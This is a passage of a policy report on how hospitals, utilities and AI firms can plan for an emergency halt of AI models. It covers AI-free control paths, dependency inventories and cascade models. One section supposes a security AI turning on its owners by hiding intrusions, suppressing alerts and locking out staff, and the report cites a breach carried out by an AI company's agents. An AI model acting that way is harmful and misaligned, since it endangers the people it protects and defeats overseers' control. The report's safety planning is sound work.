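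The halt would also force some attackers onto weaker tools, because they use hosted frontier models through stolen accounts or by getting round the safeguards. The government acted in June for roughly this reason. Capdevielle assumes that attackers already have frontier models or something almost as powerful. A halt would remove any that are hosted, and the AISI and CAISI results suggest that "almost as powerful" exaggerates what downloaded models can do in long attacks.

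### An alert backlog

The following figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism. A hospital group's network produces 4,000 security alerts a day. A small model discards 3,600 of them, and a frontier model summarises the remaining 400 so that an analyst needs ten minutes for each. Ten analysts working eight hours a day can check 480 alerts. Without the summaries, each alert takes 15 minutes, and the analysts can check only 320 of the 400.

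| What the hospital group loses | Alerts for staff each day | Alerts they can check | Backlog after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 480 | None |
| The frontier model | 400 | 320 | 560 |
| Every trained model, with fixed rules that discard 70 percent | 1,200 | 320 | 6,160 |
| Every trained model, with no such rules | 4,000 | 320 | 25,760 |

If only the frontier model stops, two hours of overtime per analyst covers the daily shortfall. If the small model stops as well, the hospital group needs 38 analysts a day even with good rules, and 125 without them.

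An average backlog understates the danger, because a single alert may be the only sign of an intruder. If analysts picked alerts at random, they would have a 27 percent chance of checking that one on the day it arrived under the fixed rules, and an 8 percent chance without them. They would do better by starting with alerts from the most important machines. A week's delay, which a telephone company can often accept for a minor fault, gives an unnoticed intruder time to reach more of the network.

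### When the defender is the suspect

The case for keeping defensive AI running fails if that AI is the suspect. In the safe-fallback proposal's example, the model watching for cyberattacks is suspected of planning one. A security system may read every log on a network, hold powerful credentials and have permission to disconnect machines. If it turned against its owners, it could hide an intrusion and lock out the staff trying to stop it. It would also do this at every customer that used the same model, whereas an ordinary criminal usually attacks fewer organisations at a time.

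Officials therefore need to know whether the danger is people misusing a model or the model pursuing its own aims. In June 2026 the government feared misuse, and nobody claimed that Mythos 5 was working against its users. Returning it to vetted defenders made sense, and two weeks was arguably too long to wait. If the evidence suggests that a model is pursuing its own aims, defenders should be among the first to lose it, because they have given it the most access. The incidents that would trigger an emergency order under H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, are mostly of this second kind, so a standing exemption from these orders for cyber defence would be a mistake.

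While the evidence is still weak, staff can revoke the system's credentials but let it keep sorting alerts. This is easier if the system has its own identity, as Britain's NCSC recommends. Analysts would also have to check a random sample of the alerts it discards, since a system with no power to act can still suppress alerts about an intruder. If they find that it has been suppressing real attacks, they should switch it off and accept a backlog of alerts.

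Defenders can also use AI without relying on the suspect provider. The victim of an attack like the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out, would have good reason to avoid OpenAI's models in its response. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines. It would still have that model if the provider withdrew its hosted ones, but not if an order covered every trained model.

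### What can replace the missing AI

Older models can take over much of the routine work. Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in the report that led to the June order, so a programmer checking ordinary code might hardly notice the change. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their data-handling rules, customer contracts and validation procedures before sending work to a different model. A company that has made these checks in advance can switch within minutes.

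An older model gives defenders only a temporary advantage over attackers. If AISI's estimate holds, anyone could download a model as capable as the world's best on the day of the halt 4 to 7 months later. If the fallback model was already four months old, an equally capable one might be available to download on the first day. The fallback would still be worth using, but defenders could no longer count on finding a flaw before somebody with a similar model did.

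Human analysts can replace the summaries for a few weeks, though they will get tired and make mistakes. They cannot replace the filter for long, since few hospitals could find 28 extra analysts when every other hospital was looking for them too. Specialists who search for vulnerabilities by hand are even scarcer. A halt of a few days would do little harm here, because defenders can look for most flaws after it ends, but a halt of several months would leave many flaws for attackers to find first.

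Disconnecting systems protects them without any AI and reduces the number of alerts. If the hospital group's alerts come evenly from all its machines, disconnecting three-quarters of the machines would cut the 1,200 daily alerts to 300, which ten analysts can handle. How long an organisation can stay disconnected depends on what it cuts off. Marks & Spencer went without online clothing orders for more than six weeks but kept its food shops open. UNFI shut down its whole network, and its customers had bare shelves within days. A hospital could probably manage without online booking for more than six weeks, but doctors would need laboratory results the same day, on paper if necessary.

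An AI company that fears an attack during a halt may want to disconnect the network it uses to manage its data centres. That would keep intruders away from the controls, but it would also prevent the duty manager from stopping the model remotely, so the company needs to have an engineer at each site first.

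## Finding out which essential services depend on AI

Hospitals, utilities and telephone companies can prepare for a halt only if they know which of their functions would stop. No country seems to have a list of these functions, and an emergency is a bad time to start one. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper on resilience to AI accidents, Jackson (2026) warns that working out what to shut down could be impossible in the time available unless emergency managers and AI firms have prepared. One reason is that a data centre may run many customers' software on the same machines, which makes one customer's misbehaving AI hard to identify.

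Jackson wants data centres to be able to identify and stop a single customer's system. He wants emergency managers to know where AI is in use, much as they know which sites store hazardous chemicals. He also wants infrastructure operators to maintain ways of restoring service without AI, even though this costs money.

He accepts this for competitive reasons. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, so the winners will be the countries with the largest benefit after subtracting the damage. In his example, a country that gets advanced AI late but suffers 5 percent less damage eventually overtakes the leader. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI brings each country 100 a year and the leader loses 90 of that to accidents. The latecomer loses 85.5, so it gains 14.5 a year against the leader's 10. If it starts two years late, it catches up about six and a half years after the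 leader started.

The result depends on the damage being nearly as large as the benefits, and the 5 percent is an assumption. The illustration also appears to omit the cost of resilience. Jackson concedes that firms may hesitate to invest if they expect less careful neighbours to pass problems on to them. That is a good reason for a government to organise the inventory, since each firm's entry mostly helps others.

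### What an entry should record

The table shows two invented entries, one from a water utility and one from an AI company.

| Field | Alarm software at a water utility | Email filter at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Ranks alarms and suggests which valves to close | Blocks fraudulent messages to the duty manager |
| Model | A named version of a frontier model | A small classifier that changes weekly |
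| Host | A rented data centre | The email company's data centre |
| Supplier | A software firm, which rents the model from an AI company | The email company |
| Fallback | Printed priority list and radios, last tested in March | Call to a known number, never tested |
| Time until harm | Four hours | Minutes |
| On the shutdown path | No | Yes |

The model, host and supplier show which shutdown orders would stop the function. The fallback has to start within the time until harm. For the alarm software that is four hours, so the utility's staff will be two hours too late if they need six to take over. The last field shows possible blocking dependences. The email filter deserves attention before the alarm software, even though it looks trivial, because it could hold back the shutdown order itself.

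### What existing lists record

Four existing lists come closest to such an inventory: the US government's list of its own AI uses, the list of National Critical Functions kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the register set up under the EU's AI Act, and the registers of technology suppliers that EU financial firms keep. None records whether a function lies on the shutdown path.

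| List | Function | Model | Host | Supplier | Fallback | Time until harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI uses | Yes | Type of AI | No | Vendor | Whether a fail-safe exists, for some uses | No |
| National Critical Functions | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act registration | Intended purpose | Product name | No | The company that sells the system | No | No |
| EU financial registers | Yes | No | Country where data is stored and processed | Yes, with important subcontractors | Exit plans and alternative suppliers | Target recovery time |

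The US federal list of AI uses for 2025 contains 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, including 445 "high-impact" uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Only 1,818 of the entries were in use or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The rest include planned and retired systems.

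The growth of the list is a poor measure of growing dependence. Government Executive reports a 105 percent increase from 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* implies a starting count of about 2,100. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that the rise reflected a change in reporting rather than in actual use. Some agencies also don't keep the identification numbers needed to follow a use from year to year.

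The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) accounts for most of the gaps in the table. Agencies must name the vendor, but need not state where the model runs, what would replace it or how soon its loss would do harm. They must report whether there is an "appropriate fail-safe" only for fully deployed, high-impact uses.

Agencies may also report common commercial uses of AI collectively, such as sorting incoming email, planning travel routes and managing security controls. But carrying out a shutdown may depend on both email sorting and security controls. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report, and the list does not cover private utilities' own use of AI.

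The National Critical Functions are a list of services that would make a good first column for an AI inventory, though someone would still have to record which AI systems each service depends on. CISA's *National Critical Functions* defines them as functions so vital that their disruption would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. CISA published the first set in spring 2019 (Kolasky (2021), in *Status Update on the National Critical Functions*). There are 55, including supplying water and managing wastewater, and CISA has broken each into smaller functions to find where failures might occur (Egli (2021), in *CISA National Critical Functions Updates Reflect Reframing of How Risks Are Managed*).

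The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell certain high-risk AI systems to register them, including systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure such as electricity or water supply. An ordinary demand forecaster would probably not count, and the Act excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Sellers list critical infrastructure systems in national registers, so there is no public EU-wide list, and the power companies that use the systems register nothing. The rules for these systems do not apply until December 2027, so there is no meaningful count yet.

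The financial registers are the best model for a national inventory. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, including an assessment of how hard each important supplier would be to replace. In November 2025, supervisors used the registers to designate 19 suppliers as critical to the sector. Most are cloud, software, data or telecommunications companies, and none mainly develops AI models.

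The registers have no field for whether a service uses AI, so the same entry could describe a plain database or one that stops working without a frontier model. They are also hard to complete accurately. In a 2024 trial, only 6.5 percent of the registers from nearly 1,000 firms passed all 116 data checks, although many of the others failed only a few.

### The sector risk assessments and Senator Warner's bill

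The US government has also tried to assess AI in privately owned infrastructure. A presidential order in October 2023 gave the agencies responsible for each sector 90 days to report on that sector's AI risks. The Government Accountability Office audits the government for Congress, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviewed all 17 reports.

Every report listed uses of AI, real or potential, and 16 proposed ways to reduce the risks. None worked out the level of risk, which depends on how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and only one gave any likelihoods. Seven only partly connected their proposals to particular risks, and the other ten did not connect them at all. Most agencies told GAO they had found AI uses hard to identify, and GAO's David Hinchman told MeriTalk that they were "just starting to keep those records".

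The assessments also concentrated on dangers other than a shutdown. CISA gave the agencies three categories of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and AI that malfunctions because of poor design. The sudden loss of AI that works properly fits none of them. One report did recommend backup systems and kill switches for compromised AI systems, which is close to planning for a shutdown.

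Progress since then has been slow. GAO asked the Department of Homeland Security to improve its guidance, but the department paused related work for a wider policy review. GAO reported that, as of February 2026, the department expected to finish in March 2027. President Trump had also revoked the order behind the assessments. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes an administration proposal to transfer core responsibilities to the states. This could make it harder to notice that a water company in one state depends on a data centre in another. CISA has also lost about 30 percent of its staff. Mark Montgomery, a cyber policy expert, told Cybersecurity Dive that the cut would "hurt in every area".

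Senator Mark Warner's Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act would restart part of this work. He introduced it on 10 June 2026, and it does not appear to have advanced since. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January. *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (2026), from Warner's office, says the bill would give CISA nine months to update the plans for all 16 infrastructure sectors, and that some of these plans are more than a decade old. Nextgov's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026) calls them the government's basic playbook for managing risks to the economy.

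CISA would also have to assess each sector's exposure to threats such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and weaknesses in AI supply chains. The supply chain assessment might reveal some dependence on AI, but Warner's office does not mention an inventory of services that need AI. CISA could add one under the bill.

### Finding loops with a dependency graph

To find circular dependences, planners need a *dependency graph*, a diagram in which each service is a point (a node) with an arrow to everything it needs, because a list of separate entries cannot show them. In this invented example, the telephone company's management software will not start until a trained model has sorted its alarms, and the login service sends staff their codes by telephone.

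| Service | What it needs in order to start |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Nothing else on the list |
| Telephones | Electricity, alarm-sorting model |
| Login service | Electricity, telephones |
| Data centre | Electricity, login service |
| Alarm-sorting model | Data centre |

To find a restart order, planners start a service that needs no other service, cross it off the other services' lists of needs, and repeat. Here they start electricity and then get stuck, because each remaining service needs another that hasn't started. Whenever this happens, there is a loop, which they can find by following the arrows until a service comes up twice. In this case, telephones need the model, which needs the data centre, which needs the login service, which needs telephones.

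Removing any one of these four arrows breaks the loop, but not every choice helps in a halt. If staff get their login codes on paper, the restart order becomes electricity, login service, data centre, model, telephones, so the telephones still need the AI that the authorities want to keep off. If the telephone company sorts alarms by fixed rules instead, the order is electricity, telephones, login service, data centre, and the model can stay off for as long as necessary.

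A computer can do this quickly for thousands of services, provided the arrows are right. A simple graph treats every need as essential, so it can report a loop even where a service has an alternative, such as a telephone exchange that runs on either mains power or a generator. It also omits how long a service can run without something it needs. The exchange can run without mains power for the first few hours, which may be long enough to restore the mains.

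It helps to label the arrows by type. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, distinguish four:

- **Physical:** one service needs another's material output, as a telephone mast needs electricity.
- **Cyber:** a service needs information that arrives over a network, such as a forecast from a hosted model.
- **Geographic:** one local event can disable both, as when a messaging service shares a building with a suspect model.
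- **Logical:** the link works through laws, markets or human decisions, as when an insurer's rules stop a pharmacy from handing out medicine.

A software inventory would mainly show the cyber links. Finding the geographic links requires street addresses, and finding the logical links requires someone who knows the contracts and regulations.

### How far losses spread

A graph shows that telephones and electricity depend on each other, as they did in the Iberian blackout, but not how much damage passes between them. Haimes and Jiang (2001) proposed a way to estimate this, the *inoperability input-output model*, which adapts the economist Wassily Leontief's method for tracing trade between industries:

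*q* = *Aq* + *c*

Here *q* lists the share of normal output that each sector ultimately loses, and *c* lists the share that each loses directly. Each number in the table *A* gives the fraction of one sector's loss that spreads to another. The direct losses from a halt would go in *c*, and an AI inventory would help planners estimate them.

Suppose a halt costs telecommunications 20 percent of their output directly and leaves power untouched. Power takes on 0.3 of telecommunications' loss, and telecommunications take on 0.6 of power's. If *t* and *p* are the final losses, then:

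*t* = 0.20 + 0.6*p*

*p* = 0.3*t*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *t* = 0.20 / (1 − 0.18), or about 24 percent, and *p* is about 7 percent. The initial 20 percent loss in telecommunications reduces power by 6 percent, which reduces telecommunications by another 3.6 percent, and so on. Each round is 18 percent as large as the one before, so the total losses level off.

The model also shows how much a backup would help. If the power companies' own radios cut their dependence on telecommunications from 0.3 to 0.15, telecommunications still lose about 22 percent, but power's loss falls by more than half, to about 3.3 percent. With much stronger links, the model gives impossible results. If both fractions were 0.9, the calculated loss for telecommunications would be 105 percent, which is a sign that they might stop completely.

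Real values for these fractions are hard to obtain. Researchers often estimate them from what industries buy from each other, but a utility may spend very little on telephones and still be unable to restart its network without them. The fractions also change over time. Many mobile masts have batteries, so a figure of 0.6 might be far too high for the first hour of a blackout and too low for the tenth. The model is therefore more useful for comparing backups than for forecasting what would happen on a particular day.

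### Sudden collapse in coupled networks

In the inoperability model, doubling the direct loss doubles the final loss. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) showed that linked networks can behave very differently. The paper models two networks in which each node and its partner in the other network depend on each other, as a power station and a communications hub might. A node works only if its partner works and it remains connected to the main surviving part of its own network. Each failure can therefore cut off other nodes, whose partners then fail too.

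In random networks, where each node has *k* links on average, the share *P* of nodes that survive the cascade satisfies:

*P* = *p*(1 − *e*<sup>−*kP*</sup>)²

*p* is the share of nodes left after the initial failures. The expression in brackets is the chance that a node is still connected to the main part of its network. It is squared because the node and its partner must both be connected. For a single network, it is not squared.

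With four links per node, a single network shrinks gradually and falls apart only after losing three-quarters of its nodes. Two coupled networks behave as follows:

| Nodes that fail at first | Nodes that still work after the cascade |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | About 56 percent |
| 38 percent | About 37 percent |
| 40 percent | Almost none |

If real infrastructure behaved like this, a small drill would be falsely reassuring, because a system might cope with losing 30 percent of its sites but collapse if it lost 40 percent.

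Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) then let some nodes work without a partner. With enough of these independent nodes, the network declined gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. Schneider and colleagues (2013), in *Towards designing robust coupled networks*, found that avoiding sudden collapse took about a fifth as many independent nodes when they were chosen by how many of the network's shortest routes pass through them, rather than at random. That supports making a few central telephone exchanges and control centres independent first if a country cannot afford to do it everywhere.

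The main objection to these models is that they leave out the physics of real grids. When a power line fails, its current moves to other lines according to their electrical properties and may overload one far away. In Buldyrev's model, failure spreads only through lost connections and lost partners. A real power station also keeps running when a communications hub fails, because its governors still work, and a cut-off area with its own generators may still have power.

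*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali et al., 2017) compared the simple model with more realistic simulations of linked power and communications systems. In all but the most extreme case, closer links made the power system less vulnerable, because operators could use communications to limit the damage. This reverses the simple model's conclusion, so emergency plans should not use its thresholds. But the benefit depends on working communications, which a widespread AI shutdown could disrupt.

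Neither kind of model represents a halt very well. Buldyrev and colleagues remove nodes at random, while a halt would remove every function that uses the same AI model or building. Planners can simulate this only with an inventory that identifies those AI models and buildings.

### What inventories miss

An organisation may not know its suppliers' suppliers. In a list of federal AI uses, Government Executive found 102 uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and 25 mentions of Anthropic's Claude. When the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, officials could start with those 25 mentions. But Copilot relies on OpenAI's models and, for some features, on Anthropic's, so an official searching the list for "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" could miss an entry that names only Microsoft.

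A utility's software can also change without anyone there deciding to change it. A supplier may add a trained model in a routine update, or replace a small model on the utility's server with one in a data centre. The utility's record of that software would then be wrong. A contract could require suppliers to report such changes, but a small utility may have little power to insist, and a supplier may not know what its own suppliers have changed.

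Staff may also use AI unofficially. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78 percent of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Microsoft benefits from publicising this problem because it sells official alternatives. Losing most of these tools would probably do no harm. A more serious case would be a dispatcher who has relied on a chatbot to plan fuel deliveries for a year without telling the manager, who will then record the route planning as manual.

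A utility can estimate how many uses of AI it has missed by comparing two separate counts. Suppose a staff survey finds 40 uses and network records reveal 30, with 20 appearing in both. The survey found two-thirds of the uses that the network records revealed. If it also found two-thirds of all uses, the total is 60. The two counts together found 50, so they missed about ten. The true number is probably higher, since both counts may miss a model deep inside a supplier's product.

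A utility may discover the remaining uses only when they stop working. To find them, it could block its connections to outside AI services at one site for an hour, with staff ready to restore them, and record what fails. Blocking only the AI companies' addresses would miss suppliers that call an AI model from their own servers, so suppliers would have to take part in the test. A one-hour test would also miss reliance on an AI forecast that nobody needs until the next morning.

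## Rules and designs that keep AI out of control paths

Once an organisation knows where it uses AI, it can decide which functions should run without AI. Chemical engineers settled a similar question long before modern AI. In a typical plant, a controller keeps a reactor at the right temperature by adjusting a cooling valve. A separate emergency shutdown system, with its own sensor, logic and valve, cuts off the feed if the reactor gets too hot. The shutdown system still works when the controller fails because the two share as little as possible.

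### Independence in functional safety

*Functional safety* is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, applies to all industries, covers a system's whole life and uses probabilities of failure (Mariani, 2023, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*). The standard sets four levels for protective systems that rarely have to act. At level 1, the probability that a system fails when needed is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

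IEC 61511 applies these ideas to chemical plants and refineries. It requires engineers to keep the ordinary controller separate from the shutdown system, and independent enough not to weaken it, unless they also build the controller to the safety standard. They must normally also provide a manual control, such as an emergency button, that bypasses the shutdown system's logic and closes the final valves. An emergency power-off button serves the same purpose in a data centre.

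Suppose the reactor's controller loses control of the temperature once in 10 years, and the shutdown system fails 1 time in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, the reactor overheats about once in 10,000 years. Using the same trained model in both systems would link the failures, because an AI halt would remove the model from both at once.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has little on AI. It lists AI that corrects faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4, so engineers who use it anyway have to justify the choice. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) notes that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It sorts uses of AI by role, as in the table below. The last column is an inference about an AI shutdown, which the document does not discuss.

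| Level | Role of the AI | What a halt would remove |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | It can make decisions within a safety system | The safety function, unless it has a backup |
| A2 | It assists a safety system without deciding, for example by diagnosing faults | The assistance |
| B1 and B2 | Engineers use it only while developing the safety system | Nothing at first |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Some extra protection |
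| D | It is so well separated that it cannot affect the safety function | Nothing that safety depends on |

ISO/IEC TR 5469 also sorts AI technology by whether engineers can check it. Existing standards are enough for Class I, but Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the document was published. The document's example scheme allows only models that finish learning before they go into service, except at level D.

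One of the designs it describes is close to an AI-free path. A monitor watches the AI's output and, if the output looks unsafe, switches to a simpler backup built without AI. The backup may perform worse, or may just turn the power off. In another design, conventional software keeps the AI's output within upper and lower limits. Only the first design prepares a plant for an AI halt, because the limits in the second cannot run the plant when the AI produces no output.

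ISO/IEC TR 5469 is informative, so nobody has to follow it, according to the certification company Nemko. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would set requirements. According to the German standards institute DIN, it covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-run equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute.

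### Advice from security agencies and suppliers

In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine security agencies from seven countries write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps and breakers. Their reason is that such AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

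The agencies are less concerned about smaller models. Some modern controllers already run lightweight trained models to spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. For AI in general, the agencies advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, warning that when AI directly influences equipment, a problem can grow before staff notice it.

The advice on failure from CISA and its partners would help most in a halt. They say operators should make sure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and should decide in advance what level of performance triggers the change. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. They also suggest that operators ask suppliers whether a product works without a constant internet connection and whether its AI features can be switched off. These questions matter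 because some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to function.

An operator who followed all this advice would have most of an AI-free control path. But the document does not specify how long the fallback should last, and it was written for an AI system that malfunctions or is attacked at one site. The advice is also voluntary, according to the document's disclaimer.

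Equipment makers have proposed a rule that is firmer but leaves a larger gap. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, by Tim Roxey and a supplier working group (2025), draws a "bright line" around the most critical controls, such as those whose failure could cause a cascading blackout. For these controls, generative AI may advise a person but may not act alone. The group included staff from ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric. It met under the International Society of Automation, which has not adopted the paper as its official position.

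Roxey's group would let other machine learning act without an operator even in the most critical systems, including advanced safety systems. It argues that engineers can test such models because they can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. But a deterministic model can still have far too many possible inputs to test, which is why ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes evaluating such models statistically. Earlier test results also may not apply to models that keep adjusting as they run, which the group mentions too. Whether or not these models are safe, a plant that used them in its safety systems would lose part of its protection if an order stopped every trained model.

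Human approval has limits too. In one of the group's invented incidents, an operator follows an AI assistant's advice on how much power an electric-vehicle charging station may draw. The forecast behind the advice is wrong, so the station overloads its line and the area loses power. The group concludes that an automatic check against live grid measurements would have prevented the failure.

### What laws and governments require

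The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid led some American senators to look for simpler equipment. *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report on the bill, says that the attack could have been worse and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities. *King Legislation Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks*, from Senator King's office, says the sponsor aimed to examine replacing automated systems with "low-tech redundancies" such as manual procedures. The bill also mentioned "analog and nondigital control systems", according to Utility Dive.

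Congress passed the measure in December 2019 as part of the annual defence law. It paid for research but did not require utilities to install manual backups. The Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)* describes a two-year pilot programme to evaluate ways of isolating the most critical control systems, along with a working group to write a national engineering strategy. The Senate committee's version authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for the working group and reports, made participation voluntary and gave officials no new regulatory powers. Participation in the task force that followed was also voluntary, according to the department's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force*.

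California's SB 1011 would have gone further in the version that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February, which is summarised in CalMatters' *SB 1011* (2026). Gas and electric utilities that used automated decision systems would have had to give qualified staff a way to change or override the output. Before fully deploying a high-risk system, they would have had to file a safety plan and run the system in a staging mode. If the system contributed to an outage affecting more than 500 customers, they would have had to report the outage within 24 hours.

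Lawmakers then replaced most of these rules with instructions to the state's utilities commission. Under the May text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) reproduces, the commission would have had until 1 January 2028 to set standards for AI at investor-owned utilities. Those utilities would have had to disclose which types of model they used and how, and keep enough staff for meaningful human review. The commission could have prohibited a model that would harm safe, affordable and reliable service. The May amendments also removed a guarantee that reviewers could reject a model's output without being punished for it.

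Three committees approved the bill, but McNerney had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). Lawmakers took no further action before the end-of-August deadline for passing bills, so he would have to introduce it again. The disclosures would have given California part of the inventory that no country seems to have. The staffing rule might also have preserved some manual skills. But staff can override a forecast only if they have something to replace it with, and the bill did not require a fallback that works without AI.

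The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties for AI safety components in critical infrastructure do not apply until December 2027. Sellers will then have to design these components so that people can oversee them, disregard or override their output, and stop them in a safe state. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust but does not require the backup to be free of AI. Its preamble describes safety components as protecting infrastructure but says they "are not necessary in order for the system to function". A model that a water company needs to keep pumping could therefore fall outside the category, although losing it in a shutdown would do more damage than losing a safety component.

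Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of governments reserving a decision for people. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political statements with no inspections, and they leave room for AI in the sensors and analysis that inform the decision, so a president could control the order and still depend on a model to learn that an attack was under way.

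| Rule | Does it ban AI? | Does it require a human override? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | No, but IEC 61508 discourages one use | A manual shutdown control is normally required | Often, through regulators or contracts |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | No | No |
| CISA and partners | They advise against language models for safety decisions | They advise it | No |
| Suppliers' bright line | Only generative AI acting alone in the most critical controls | Yes, for generative AI | No |
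| Securing Energy Infrastructure Act | No | No | Yes, but it only funds research |
| California's SB 1011 | The commission could have banned particular models | Yes at first, later human review | No, it did not pass |
| EU AI Act | Not for these safety components | Yes | From December 2027 |
| Nuclear commitments | Only from making the final decision | Yes | Politically, not legally |

None of these rules requires an essential service to show that it can run with every trained model switched off.

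### Three degrees of "AI-free"

A utility that wants an AI-free control path has to decide how much AI to exclude. The least demanding standard is that no trained model runs while people use the path. That is enough for the first hours of a halt, and staff can test it by switching off every model and using the path.

A stricter standard is that equipment can be maintained without AI. A circuit breaker may contain no AI model, but the manufacturer's technicians may use a chatbot to diagnose its faults, and the program that changes its settings may require an online login screened by a model. These dependences matter when something breaks, which becomes more likely the longer the shutdown lasts. A supervisor could test for them by putting a fault in a spare breaker and asking a technician to repair it using only paper manuals and parts in stock.

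The strictest option is to allow no AI-written code. Such code keeps running after the model that wrote it stops, so it does not create a circular dependence by itself. But a hostile model may have planted a flaw in the code before anyone suspected the model, or several products may share a mistake because the same model wrote part of each.

This degree has become very hard to reach. AI laboratories, including Anthropic, report that AI now writes most of their code. Makers of industrial equipment may be more cautious, but their products include operating systems and software libraries from many other firms. There is no reliable way to tell from finished code whether a person or an AI wrote it. A utility could keep software versions from before AI coding tools became common, but it would miss security updates, which are increasingly likely to contain AI-written code.

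If a small device can be tested completely, it does not matter who wrote its program. Suppose a device has 16 on-off inputs and no memory, so its output depends only on the present inputs. There are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible input combinations, and a machine testing ten a second can try them all in under two hours. Larger programs need mathematical proofs of their behaviour, and Roxey's group reports that some engineers see 20,000 lines of code as the upper limit for such methods. The group also reports that, for some very high-impact systems, engineers got round this limit by using a simple logic device, which they could test completely, to constrain a complex controller.

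It makes sense to apply these degrees unequally. Every part of a shutdown path should work without a model, and any part that has to last more than a few days should also be repairable without one. The strictest degree is probably worth the trouble only for the few devices that authenticate the order and break the circuit. A hard-wired switch meets that degree easily because it contains no code.

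### A checklist for one telephone order

Suppose a grid control centre has to tell a crew at a substation to disconnect a data centre. The engineers in charge could check the path as follows:

1. **Authority.** Both ends have a printed list of who may give the order, including deputies for nights and holidays.
2. **Authentication.** The crew checks a code from a sealed sheet or calls back on a number it already has.
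3. **Telephone.** The call avoids any network core or exchange that the halt would close. Staff have switched off models that block suspected spam calls or suppress background noise, and have made a test call without them.
4. **Power.** Batteries at both ends, and at every exchange between them, outlast the longest expected delay.
5. **Wording.** The caller names the substation and breaker, the crew repeats the order, and the caller confirms it. North American grid operators already use this method for spoken instructions.
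6. **Access.** The crew has a mechanical key and a paper diagram.
7. **Switching.** Somebody can open the breaker by hand, and has done so during planned maintenance.
8. **Backup power.** A second call reaches an engineer inside the data centre, who shuts down its batteries and generators.
9. **Confirmation.** The crew looks at the breaker's position and a meter, then reports by telephone.
10. **Restart.** The crew locks the breaker open, and both ends know who may order it closed.

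An order succeeds only if every step works, so small weaknesses add up. As an invented example, suppose an order has eight steps that can fail independently. If each works 99 percent of the time, the order succeeds about 92 percent of the time. If one of them, such as getting a crew to the site, works only 90 percent of the time, the order's success rate falls to about 84 percent. A second crew that fails independently would bring it back to about 92 percent. A utility should therefore find its weakest step before buying a second copy of everything.

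### Objections

Some engineers will object that AI makes equipment more reliable, so removing it causes accidents, and they may be right about particular uses. In a fictional example from CISA and its partners, a company uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and hopes to cut downtime by a quarter. The company can keep that benefit under separation because the model can still advise the maintenance team, provided the generator's protective relays work without it.

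The company also has to avoid counting on the benefit when it designs its protection. Suppose AI halves how often the chemical reactor's controller fails, from once in 10 years to once in 20. If the shutdown system fails 1 time in 1,000, the reactor overheats once in 20,000 years, and a halt returns it to the old rate of once in 10,000. But if managers had used the improvement to justify a cheaper shutdown system that fails 1 time in 500, the reactor would overheat once in 5,000 years during a halt, twice as often as before the plant adopted AI. The objection is harder to answer where a model does something in milliseconds that no fixed rule does well. In those cases, the operator may have to slow or stop the equipment during a halt.

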